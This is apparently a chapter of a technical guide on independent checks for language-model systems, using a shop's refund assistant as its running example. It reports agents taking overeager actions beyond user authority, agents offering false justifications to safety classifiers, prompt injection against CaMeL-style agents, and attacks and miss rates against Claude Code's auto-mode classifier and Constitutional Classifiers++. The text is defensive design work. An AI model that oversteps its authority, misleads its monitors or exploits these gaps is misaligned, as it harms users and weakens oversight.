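### How well models review their own answers

Early research disagreed about whether a model can correct itself without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on the task. They had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers with no new information. In one task, the models had to find values that made a logical formula true. Reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

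On harder questions about reasoning and expert knowledge, up to 13.25% of answers went from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that rate on one set of multiple-choice questions, losing more than a third of the answers it originally got right. It also corrected 12.75% of its answers, so its accuracy fell only slightly, from 35% to 34.5%.

Reviewing helped more often than it hurt, so it is a reasonable way to improve a draft. But it worked best on the logical formulas, which a short program can check without error. For most other questions, the model needs information it didn't have the first time. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) similarly found that correction was steadier when models could consult outside sources.

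A model that judges its own work might also favour it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer both times. To allow for general preferences about style, they then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

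Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Self-preference varies too much between models for the shop to assume that a given model is biased for or against its own answers.

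A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose those answers nearly as often, so only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. But some models still had a clear bias. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

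Most of these judges were older models, and they compared two answers, whereas an output checker usually accepts or rejects one. The result still suggests that the shop should worry less about the checker's favouritism than about its lack of knowledge. As the voucher example showed, a model that can't work out the right refund is bad at judging whether a refund is right. Having a similar model review the answer won't help much unless it also gets information the assistant lacked, such as the order record.

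Clear criteria may help with both problems. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persists even when judges have written criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a set of health questions. But the bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

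### Five kinds of independence

Sion and April adapt their account of independence from IEEE 1012, a standard for checking critical software, under which the checkers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. For a language model system, five things are worth separating.

| What is separate | In the shop | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The checker doesn't see the assistant's reasoning or explanations | The checker adopts the assistant's misreading or accepts a bad excuse | The checker may lack a fact it needs, and has to repeat some of the work |
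| Model | A different model does the checking | Both models make the same mistake because of similar training | The shop has a second model to pay for and test, and it may be a weaker one |
| Objective | The checker's task is to apply the policy, not to complete refunds | The checker passes bad requests because passing counts as success | A checker rewarded only for finding violations will block too much |
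| Control | The assistant can't call, configure or stop the checker | The assistant skips the check or loosens its settings | Every request waits for the check, and refunds stop if the checker fails |
| Privileges | The assistant can't move money or edit order records, and the checker can only read them | The assistant bypasses the check or changes the records it relies on | The shop has to build and maintain separate accounts and permissions |

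A new conversation with the same model gives the checker a separate context but not a separate model. Using another company's model provides a separate model, but the checker still shares context with the assistant if it reads the assistant's explanation before judging a request. We saw earlier that different models often share mistakes, so the fact that a checker comes from another company is weak evidence that it is independent.

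Developers often give an assistant a list of tools and let it decide when to use them. If they include the refund checker in that list, they accidentally let the assistant control when the check runs. The assistant will probably call the checker when a request looks doubtful, but some dangerous requests look fine. The software around the assistant should run the check on every request instead.

Sion and April also recommend that a checker report faults but not fix them. If the guard model rewrites a bad reply, it becomes a second generator, and its new reply needs checking too. They would keep the tests hidden from the builder even after a failure, and tell the builder only which input failed, what the program did and which requirement it broke. The builder then has less information for the repair.

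### What a fresh context added in one study

The October 2026 experiment by Sion and April on three small services also separated the effect of context from the effect of the model. The services handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service and tests for it from a specification. A verifier then wrote more tests in a new conversation. The researchers measured how many of 46 inserted faults each set of tests detected, and ran the experiment five times per service.

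| Who wrote the tests | What the model could see | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | The specification, some supplied tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new conversation | The specification | 90.6% |
| The same model in a new conversation | The specification and the code | 93.7% |
| The same model in a new conversation | The specification first, then the code | 95.4% |
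| GPT-5.5 in a new conversation | The specification first, then the code | 85.1% |

The main comparison was between the builder's tests and those of the verifier that saw the specification first and then the code. Of the 46 faults, the verifier's tests detected 11 more often than the builder's, the builder's detected one more often, and the two tied on the other 34. A split this uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses).

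One of these faults tied a payment's identifier to the customer's current login session instead of to the customer. The identifier is meant to stop the same payment from going through twice, so a customer who logged out and back in could trigger a second payment. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten chances, while the verifier caught them in six of the ten.

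GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's tests, and it didn't detect any fault more often than the Claude verifier did. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so this result could reflect GPT-5.5's ability at this task rather than the value of using a different provider. GPT-5.5 also used only about 55% as many tokens as the Claude verifier.

False oracles, which are tests that reject a correct program, made up 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests, but a single one is enough to block a release. The best-performing verifier blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, mostly because the researchers' software had failed to run some tests properly. After they fixed that, it still did so in 8 of 15 runs. Neither the GPT-5.5 verifier nor the builder's tests blocked any correct programs.

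The builder in the study never produced a faulty program, so all the faults were artificial, and the experiment couldn't show whether a verifier would stop a bad release. The study's evidence covers only incomplete self-testing, not shared misreadings or pressure to pass. On the equipment service, the builder and all the Claude verifiers detected the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

The verifiers also spent tens of thousands of extra tokens on testing alone, and no condition let the builder do the same extra testing in its original conversation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a second round of testing rather than a fresh context. The earlier study by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that extra testing isn't the whole explanation, because writing more tests in the original conversation was still less effective than writing tests from the description alone.

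### Older rules for a trustworthy check

Computer security researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. He set three conditions for software that does this job:

- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
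- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A guard model can meet the first two conditions if the surrounding software is well designed, but it can't meet the third, because nobody can verify billions of parameters the way a programmer can verify 50 lines of code. That is another reason to use a fixed program for any rule it can check.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the first condition complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For example, the shop might confirm at the start of a conversation that an order is eligible for a refund. If a member of staff refunds the order by phone ten minutes later, that result is out of date, so the check has to run just before the system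 sends the money.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, adds a trusted fallback. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-tested one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine nears a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747. In the shop, the fallback could be to send a fixed message and add the request to the staff queue.

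### CaMeL: a policy enforced in ordinary code

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to agents that read untrusted text, which may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

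Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks an agent to refund the order mentioned in a customer's latest email. The privileged model sees this request but not the email, and writes a short program:

```
email = read_latest_email()
order = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
request_refund(order)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It uses the quarantined model to find the order number and labels the result with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the tool, its inputs and their labels and returns allow or deny.

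Text in the email can affect which order number the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The policy checks the order number. It could, for example, refuse any number that came from an email unless the order belongs to the sender's verified account. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar policy that allows an outgoing email with secret content only if the recipient is on an approved list.

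Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). Debenedetti and colleagues report 84% without the defence. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds that CaMeL has a high overhead and that its policies draw on a full description of the benchmark's tools and environment. A shop would have to write that description itself and revise it whenever a tool changed.

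CaMeL's policies also can't easily express rules about what must happen later, such as "every case passed to staff gets an answer", because each policy runs when the agent uses a tool. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole program before it starts, though their method can block some safe programs. Knowing where a value came from doesn't show that it is correct. If the privileged model wrote a wrong amount, the label would still show a trusted source.

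The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each is protected separately. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one agent's untrusted data can reach another as a trusted instruction. Their remedy keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents. It reduces the number of tasks completed, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

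### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Some actions are too varied for fixed rules. Claude Code can run almost any command on a developer's computer, and by default it used to ask the developer to approve each risky one. Developers accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a guard model decides instead.

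The classifier doesn't see every action. Reading files and editing files within the project go ahead without it. For the rest, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the exact command. Anthropic withholds two things:

- The agent's own messages, because the agent might offer a persuasive but false justification, such as that the user had already approved the action.
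- The results of tools, because files and web pages are where hostile instructions usually come from.

Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results, it can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" found that name in a list or invented it. But when Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. Anthropic also tried withholding the user's messages, which gave the fewest misses but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

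The classifier has two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same information and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both false positives and false negatives.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
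| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

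In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received a request to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

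The classifier now gets more context than it did in March, but the additions are facts about the environment, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination. The change followed a test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. It missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The test covered only 253 actions, in scenarios the researchers constructed, so its rates don't describe normal use. Only 160 of those actions were of a kind that goes to the classifier, and its miss rate on these was still 70.3%. Auto mode therefore falls short of complete mediation by design,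 and the classifier also makes many errors on difficult cases.

The classifier has some of the five kinds of independence. Its context is mostly separate from the agent's, and the software calls it without requiring the agent's approval. But it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't a separate kind of model. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Moving the refund limit into the payment service

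A validator that enforces the shop's $200 refund limit is safest in the payment service, which every refund has to pass through. The assistant's own software is a weak place for it if that software holds a password that allows payments of any amount.

In the new design, a refund works as follows:

1. The website tells the payment service which customer has logged in and when the customer asked for the refund.
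2. The assistant sends the order number and the items. The request has no field for an amount or for staff approval.
3. The service locks the order, so that two requests arriving together can't both draw on the same balance. It then reads the delivery date, the price paid and any earlier refunds.
4. If the order belongs to someone else or the 30 days have passed, the service refuses. Otherwise, it calculates the refund.
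5. If this refund and earlier ones on the order total more than $200, the service holds the payment and opens a case for staff. It pays only when a member of staff approves the refund from their own account.
6. The website shows the customer "paid", "held" or "refused", which it takes from the service's record rather than from the assistant's reply.

This design can meet Anderson's three conditions. The service checks every refund, as long as the shop removes any other password or tool that would let the assistant pay customers. The assistant's account can't change the limit or the order records. The rule is a few lines of code, and a programmer can test it with totals of $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01.

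The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Changing the limit now requires changing the payment service, which usually takes longer than editing a prompt. The assistant also can't make an exception without involving staff, even when a customer clearly deserves one.

A guard model should still check what the assistant tells customers, without seeing the assistant's reasoning. The payment service limits the loss from a mistake on any one order but not the total loss, and 100 mistaken refunds of $200 would come to $20,000. The shop should therefore also set a daily cap in the payment service.

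## Placing the checks and acting on a failure

A cap in the payment service limits the money lost to mistaken refunds, but it doesn't prevent false statements in replies. The shop still has to decide when to run each check and what to do with an output that fails.

### One request and four places to check it

Suppose a customer writes, 12 days after delivery, "These headphones don't fit. Can I have my money back?" The assistant looks up the order, sends a refund request to the payment service, and writes a 150-token reply. The reply appears on the customer's screen as the model writes it, at 50 tokens a second. A guard model takes half a second to judge a piece of text.

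| Where the check runs | What it can still prevent | What it can't prevent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refund request takes effect | The payment | A false statement in the reply, which the model hasn't written yet | A few milliseconds for a validator, half a second for the guard model |
| On the reply as it streams, 25 tokens at a time | The rest of the reply | Whatever the customer has already read | 1 second before the first words appear |
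| On the finished reply, before the customer sees it | The whole reply | The payment | 3.5 seconds before the first words appear |
| On the logs afterwards | The next mistake of the same kind | This mistake | None |

Only the check on the refund request comes before the money moves. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of its developer documentation, warns that a check attached to an agent doesn't run everywhere. An output check, for example, runs only for the agent that produces the final output. If the shop used one agent to talk to customers and another to handle refunds, an output check on the first wouldn't cover the second agent's requests. OpenAI therefore recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, as the shop did when it moved its limit into the payment service.

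A check on the customer's message can run before the main model starts or at the same time. Running them together saves time, but the model may request a refund before the check finishes. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check when starting the main model early would be too costly or risky.

Checking a reply as it streams means judging a sentence before it is complete. "You can have a refund after day 30" breaks the shop's policy, but the sentence might continue "only if a member of staff has approved it". Flagging the first half could raise a false alarm, while waiting for the second half could let the customer read a false promise. The shop could hold back text until the end of each sentence, although a later sentence can also change the meaning. It is simpler to hold back each reply about refunds until it is complete and stream all other replies.

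The model provider's own safety checks can also interrupt a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output. If the shop has already displayed half a reply, its website needs a way to replace the text. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also warns some customers that an error can arrive in the middle of a stream.

A check on the logs can't stop anything that has already happened, but it can use slow models and later evidence such as complaints. If it finds a false promise, staff can write to the customer and correct it. The logs can also be used to change how strict the live checks are for an account. For example, when an account has sent many requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on all its requests to some GPT-5.6 models.

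OpenAI may suspend access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a certain threshold. If an organisation doesn't send a separate identifier for each user, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. A shop that used such a model without identifiers could lose its assistant because of one customer.

### Combining two checkers

If the shop runs two checkers on a reply, it can reject the reply when either one flags it or only when both do. Suppose each catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

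With the "either" rule, a bad reply gets through only if both checkers miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so the pair catches 99% of bad replies. A good reply gets through only if both checkers pass it, so the pair rejects 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of good replies. With the "both" rule, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of bad replies and rejects 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of good ones.

Now suppose the checkers share half of their errors. Both miss the same 5% of bad replies and raise false alarms on the same 0.5% of good replies. Their remaining errors are independent.

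| Rule | Bad replies caught, independent errors | Good replies rejected, independent errors | Bad replies caught, half of errors shared | Good replies rejected, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Reject if either flags | 99% | 1.99% | 94.7% | 1.5% |
| Reject only if both flag | 81% | 0.01% | 85.3% | 0.5% |

When the checkers share errors, the two rules perform more like a single checker. The "either" rule now misses over five times as many bad replies as it would with independent errors, and the "both" rule raises 50 times as many false alarms. If the checkers made exactly the same errors, the second checker would add nothing.

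Anthropic reports that paid testers in its experiment blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier had allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Blocking a command when either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

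The two rules also differ in how often the second checker has to run. Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 daily replies are bad, and the second checker runs only when its verdict could change the result. Under the "either" rule, it runs on every reply the first checker passes, about 945, while under the "both" rule it runs only on the 55 or so that the first checker flags.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

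A cascade uses this saving by sending every output through a checker that needs little compute and only the flagged outputs through one that needs more. The second checker never receives the outputs that the first one passes, so developers set the first to flag far too many. The extra flags do little harm because a flag only sends the output to the second checker.

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, is a well-documented cascade that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It succeeds the classifiers that Anthropic trained from a written constitution. Anthropic redesigned the system because attackers could get past classifiers that judged a request and its answer separately.

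Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It reads the request, then examines the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. To compare the systems, Anthropic had testers try to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. It counted an attack as a serious failure of the system if the attack produced answers to more than five of the questions and a grading rubric rated each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

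The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or 0.0089 per thousand. Two failures are too few for a firm conclusion, because a test of this size would find two or fewer about one time in five even at the older design's rate. The time the attacks took is further evidence of improvement. Testers found four attacks on the older design that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

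The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older design, so the researchers next built a cascade. The first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second and examines all traffic. It passes on about 10%. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units,

and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433 = 77% of it. The cascade therefore costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. With a newer second-stage model and other engineering improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Its rate of serious failures was about the same, with 5 in 569,000 queries. However, experts working outside the main test programme did find attacks that worked across most questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

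Even a free second stage would have saved only another 23%, so the next large saving had to come from the first. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, which the software normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

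p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

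To train a probe to judge an answer as it streams, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't block the whole answer. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, so the label on a harmful answer also covered any harmless opening words. To avoid penalising the probe for passing those words, the researchers gave the most weight to the tokens where it was most confident of harm.

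The probe also made different errors from the separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, its scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a small classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers, as expected when the scores share fewer errors. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

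In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, which a rule requiring both to flag the exchange wouldn't allow.

| System | Computation compared with the older design | Serious failures per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic flagged |
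|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe's flag-rate figures come from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic compares this final rate with 0.38% for the system it published in 2025, but the older design in the table flagged only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe flagged less than the final system. Most of the reduction from 0.38% therefore can't be due to the probe.

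Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure and no attack that worked on all eight questions. At the previous cascade's failure rate, a test of this size would find one failure or none about half the time, so the evidence that the probe improved security is weak. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic developed the system and ran these tests itself.

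A shop that rents its model usually can't read the activations, but it can still build a cascade. A fixed program could flag replies that contain words about money, dates or returns, and send them to a guard model that reads the refund policy. This would be closer to OpenAI's first stage, which detects the topic of a text, than to Anthropic's, which looks for attacks. The program would pass "we're always flexible" because it contains none of those words, so the shop should also send the guard model a random sample of the unflagged replies.

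The average delay of a cascade can hide long waits for some users. If the shop sends 10% of replies, including those about refunds, to a guard model that takes eight seconds, the average delay is 0.8 seconds, but customers who ask about refunds wait the full eight.

### Blocking and repairing

The simplest response to a failed check is to block the output and show a fixed message, such as a link to the refund terms. To do this, the shop's software has to recognise the block. When one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the developer receives a successful response, marked as a refusal, rather than an error. If the refusal came before any output, the content is empty, so software that checks only for errors would show the customer a blank reply. A monitor that counts only errors would miss the refusal. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal as a separate event.

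A system can block one action and let the task continue. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says this makes false alarms tolerable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, and assuming false alarms are independent, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one, so ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical.

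Repair is safe when there is only one possible correction. If the assistant writes "Sure, here is the refund" before a valid JSON request, a program can delete the sentence and run the validator again. But a program that finds a refund of $480 on a $48 order shouldn't change it to $48, because the customer may have returned only part of the order.

### Asking again

Asking the model for another answer helps much less when it tends to repeat the mistake than when the error was random. Suppose 5% of replies fail the check and the shop allows one retry. If failures are independent, both attempts fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

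Now suppose half of the failures always recur. On 2.5% of questions, every attempt fails. On the other 97.5%, each attempt fails independently with probability 0.025/0.975 = 2.56%. Both attempts fail with probability

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256² = 2.56%,

or about 2.6%. The retry has removed only half of the failures, and no number of further retries can bring the rate below 2.5%.

Retries also give a bad answer more chances to get past the checker. Suppose the assistant misunderstands a clause and keeps giving the same wrong advice in different words, and the checker has a 90% chance of catching each version. With one attempt, the wrong advice reaches the customer 10% of the time. If the shop retries until an answer passes, up to five attempts in total, the wrong advice reaches the customer 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, and the log would show a successful retry whenever it passed after the first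 attempt.

A second attempt is more likely to help if it includes something new, such as the rule the reply broke or the delivery date the model ignored. Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. It also recommends setting the retry limit per request rather than per conversation, since one turn can involve several requests.

When a refund request receives no answer, the payment may still have gone through, so the software should check the payment service's record before sending the request again.

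### Handing over to another model

A fallback model is a second model that answers when a check has stopped the first from answering. Anthropic uses less capable models as fallbacks. It sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so a request that is too risky for a powerful model to answer may be acceptable for a weaker one.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains what users of its apps see. If a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 as potentially risky hacking work, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, without switching to another model. A notice tells the user about a switch, and a label names the model that answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off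 automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

The classifiers examine files, search results and anything else the model reads, so content the user never typed can trigger a switch.

Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API must turn on fallback themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three to be tried in order. After a switch, Anthropic's servers normally send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for a refusal on every turn. Fallback covers only refusals by a safety classifier, so an overloaded main model still produces an error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. Anthropic warns that error handlers and background jobs need their own fallback settings, because they often resend the requests most likely to need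 fallback.

OpenAI changed how it handles suspicious requests during 2026. Its *Cyber Safety* describes how the company automatically sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead holds the response while an additional check runs, then either continues or shows "This content can't be shown". The user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI says that this control won't switch models without telling the user.

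According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also originally altered its answers without notice when requests looked like distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised in June and replaced the alterations with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Attackers may find a visible safeguard easier to probe, but users can't correct for an altered answer if they don't know it was altered.

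Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger is that a capable model could help someone do harm. The shop's usual problem is a wrong statement about refunds, which a weaker model is more likely to make. The shop should fall back to a stronger model or to fixed text, and run the same checks on whatever the second model writes.

### Passing the case to a person

Some decisions need a person, such as whether to approve a refund above $200. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model tries to use that tool, the software pauses the task and saves its state instead of running the tool. After a person approves or rejects the request, the task resumes from the same point, even if the decision comes the next day. The order record may have changed by then, so the payment service should check it again before paying.

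People get worse at catching dangerous commands as they review more requests. In the experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, though most single actions are probably harmless.

The shop will therefore get better decisions if it sends staff fewer cases and gives them more information about each. Under the "either" rule with independent errors, two checkers would send staff about 68 cases a day, 19 of them false alarms. Each case should include the order record, the customer's own words and the rule the request broke, not just the assistant's summary.

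Repeated blocks are also a reason to involve a person. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. In March 2026, Anthropic stopped unattended runs at the same limits because they have no user to ask, but according to its current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action. This avoids losing a long task to false alarms, but it also gives the agent more attempts at actions the checker might miss.

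### When the checker is down

A checker can crash, time out or return an answer that the software can't read. The system then either rejects the output, which engineers call failing closed, or lets it through, which they call failing open. OpenAI's documentation recommends failing closed for sensitive cybersecurity actions. Claude Code's auto mode also fails closed when the server returns no verdict on an action, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

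Failing open is especially risky if an attacker can cause the failure, for example by sending a message so long that the checker times out. A service that fails closed is only as reliable as its checker. If the checker works 99.9% of the time, refunds will stop for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the shop requires verdicts from two such checkers that fail independently, refunds will stop for about 86 minutes.

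The right choice depends on what the output can do. When one Claude Code agent finishes work for another and the classifier isn't available to review it, the receiving agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work first. This is reasonable because any action the receiving agent takes still has to pass its own check. Likewise, the shop can keep answering questions about opening hours while its guard model is down, but it should stop making statements about refunds.

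The shop should build these decisions into the software before opening the assistant to customers, because a check can fail overnight, when nobody is there to decide what to do.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service refuses a refund on day 41 | No retry. The website shows "refused" and links to the terms | The same records will give the same result |
| A refund request isn't valid JSON | One retry that includes the validator's error message, then staff | Errors of form are often slips |
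| The guard model rejects a reply | One retry that names the broken rule, then fixed text | Every further attempt is another chance of a miss |
| The guard model answers "unclear" | Fixed text, and a case for staff | The policy may need a new rule |
| The guard model gives no verdict within five seconds | Fixed text for anything about refunds. Other replies go out, and the guard model checks them later from the log | A wrong answer about opening hours does less harm than an assistant that has stopped working |

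## Measuring a checker and setting its threshold

A retry or a case for staff is a sensible response to a failed check only if the checker is usually right when it objects. The shop can find out how often it is right, and how much it misses, in six steps:

1. Collect outputs from the written specification and from real traffic.
2. Have two people label them separately, and measure how often they disagree.
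3. Run the checker on the labelled outputs and count its misses and false alarms.
4. Choose a threshold (the score at which the checker blocks) from the cost of each kind of error.
5. Run the checker silently on live traffic.
6. Let it start blocking.

### Collecting outputs to label

The test set for a checker starts with the examples in the specification, since someone has already decided the right verdict on each. But these cover only problems that somebody thought of, so the set also needs real replies from the assistant. If 50 in every 1,000 replies are bad, staff would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen replies to find 300 bad ones.

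The shop should label the replies that the guard model flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Labelling only the flagged replies would save work, but that set would contain none of the bad replies the guard missed. Suppose the guard flags 1,100 of 20,000 replies, and staff find that 800 of the flagged ones are bad. They also read 1,000 of the 18,900 replies it passed and find 10 bad ones. If 1% of all the passed replies are bad, the guard missed about 189 and caught 800 out of 989, or 81%. This estimate depends heavily on those 10 replies, so the true figure could plausibly be from 70% to 90%.

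The people labelling shouldn't see the guard's verdict, because they may defer to it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a classifier that sorts reported incidents into categories, and uses blind labelling for this reason. Of the incidents the classifier put in a category, the share that belonged there ranged from 93% for one category to 13% for another. The shop should likewise measure each of its rules separately.

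Public test sets are a poor substitute for the shop's own, partly because a guard's developers may have trained it on them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector of attacks on language models had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on examples it had never seen. A developer in the shop can also inflate the guard's score, on a smaller scale, by repeatedly rewriting its policy to fit the test examples, so half of the set should stay unused until the final test.

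### Two labels for every output

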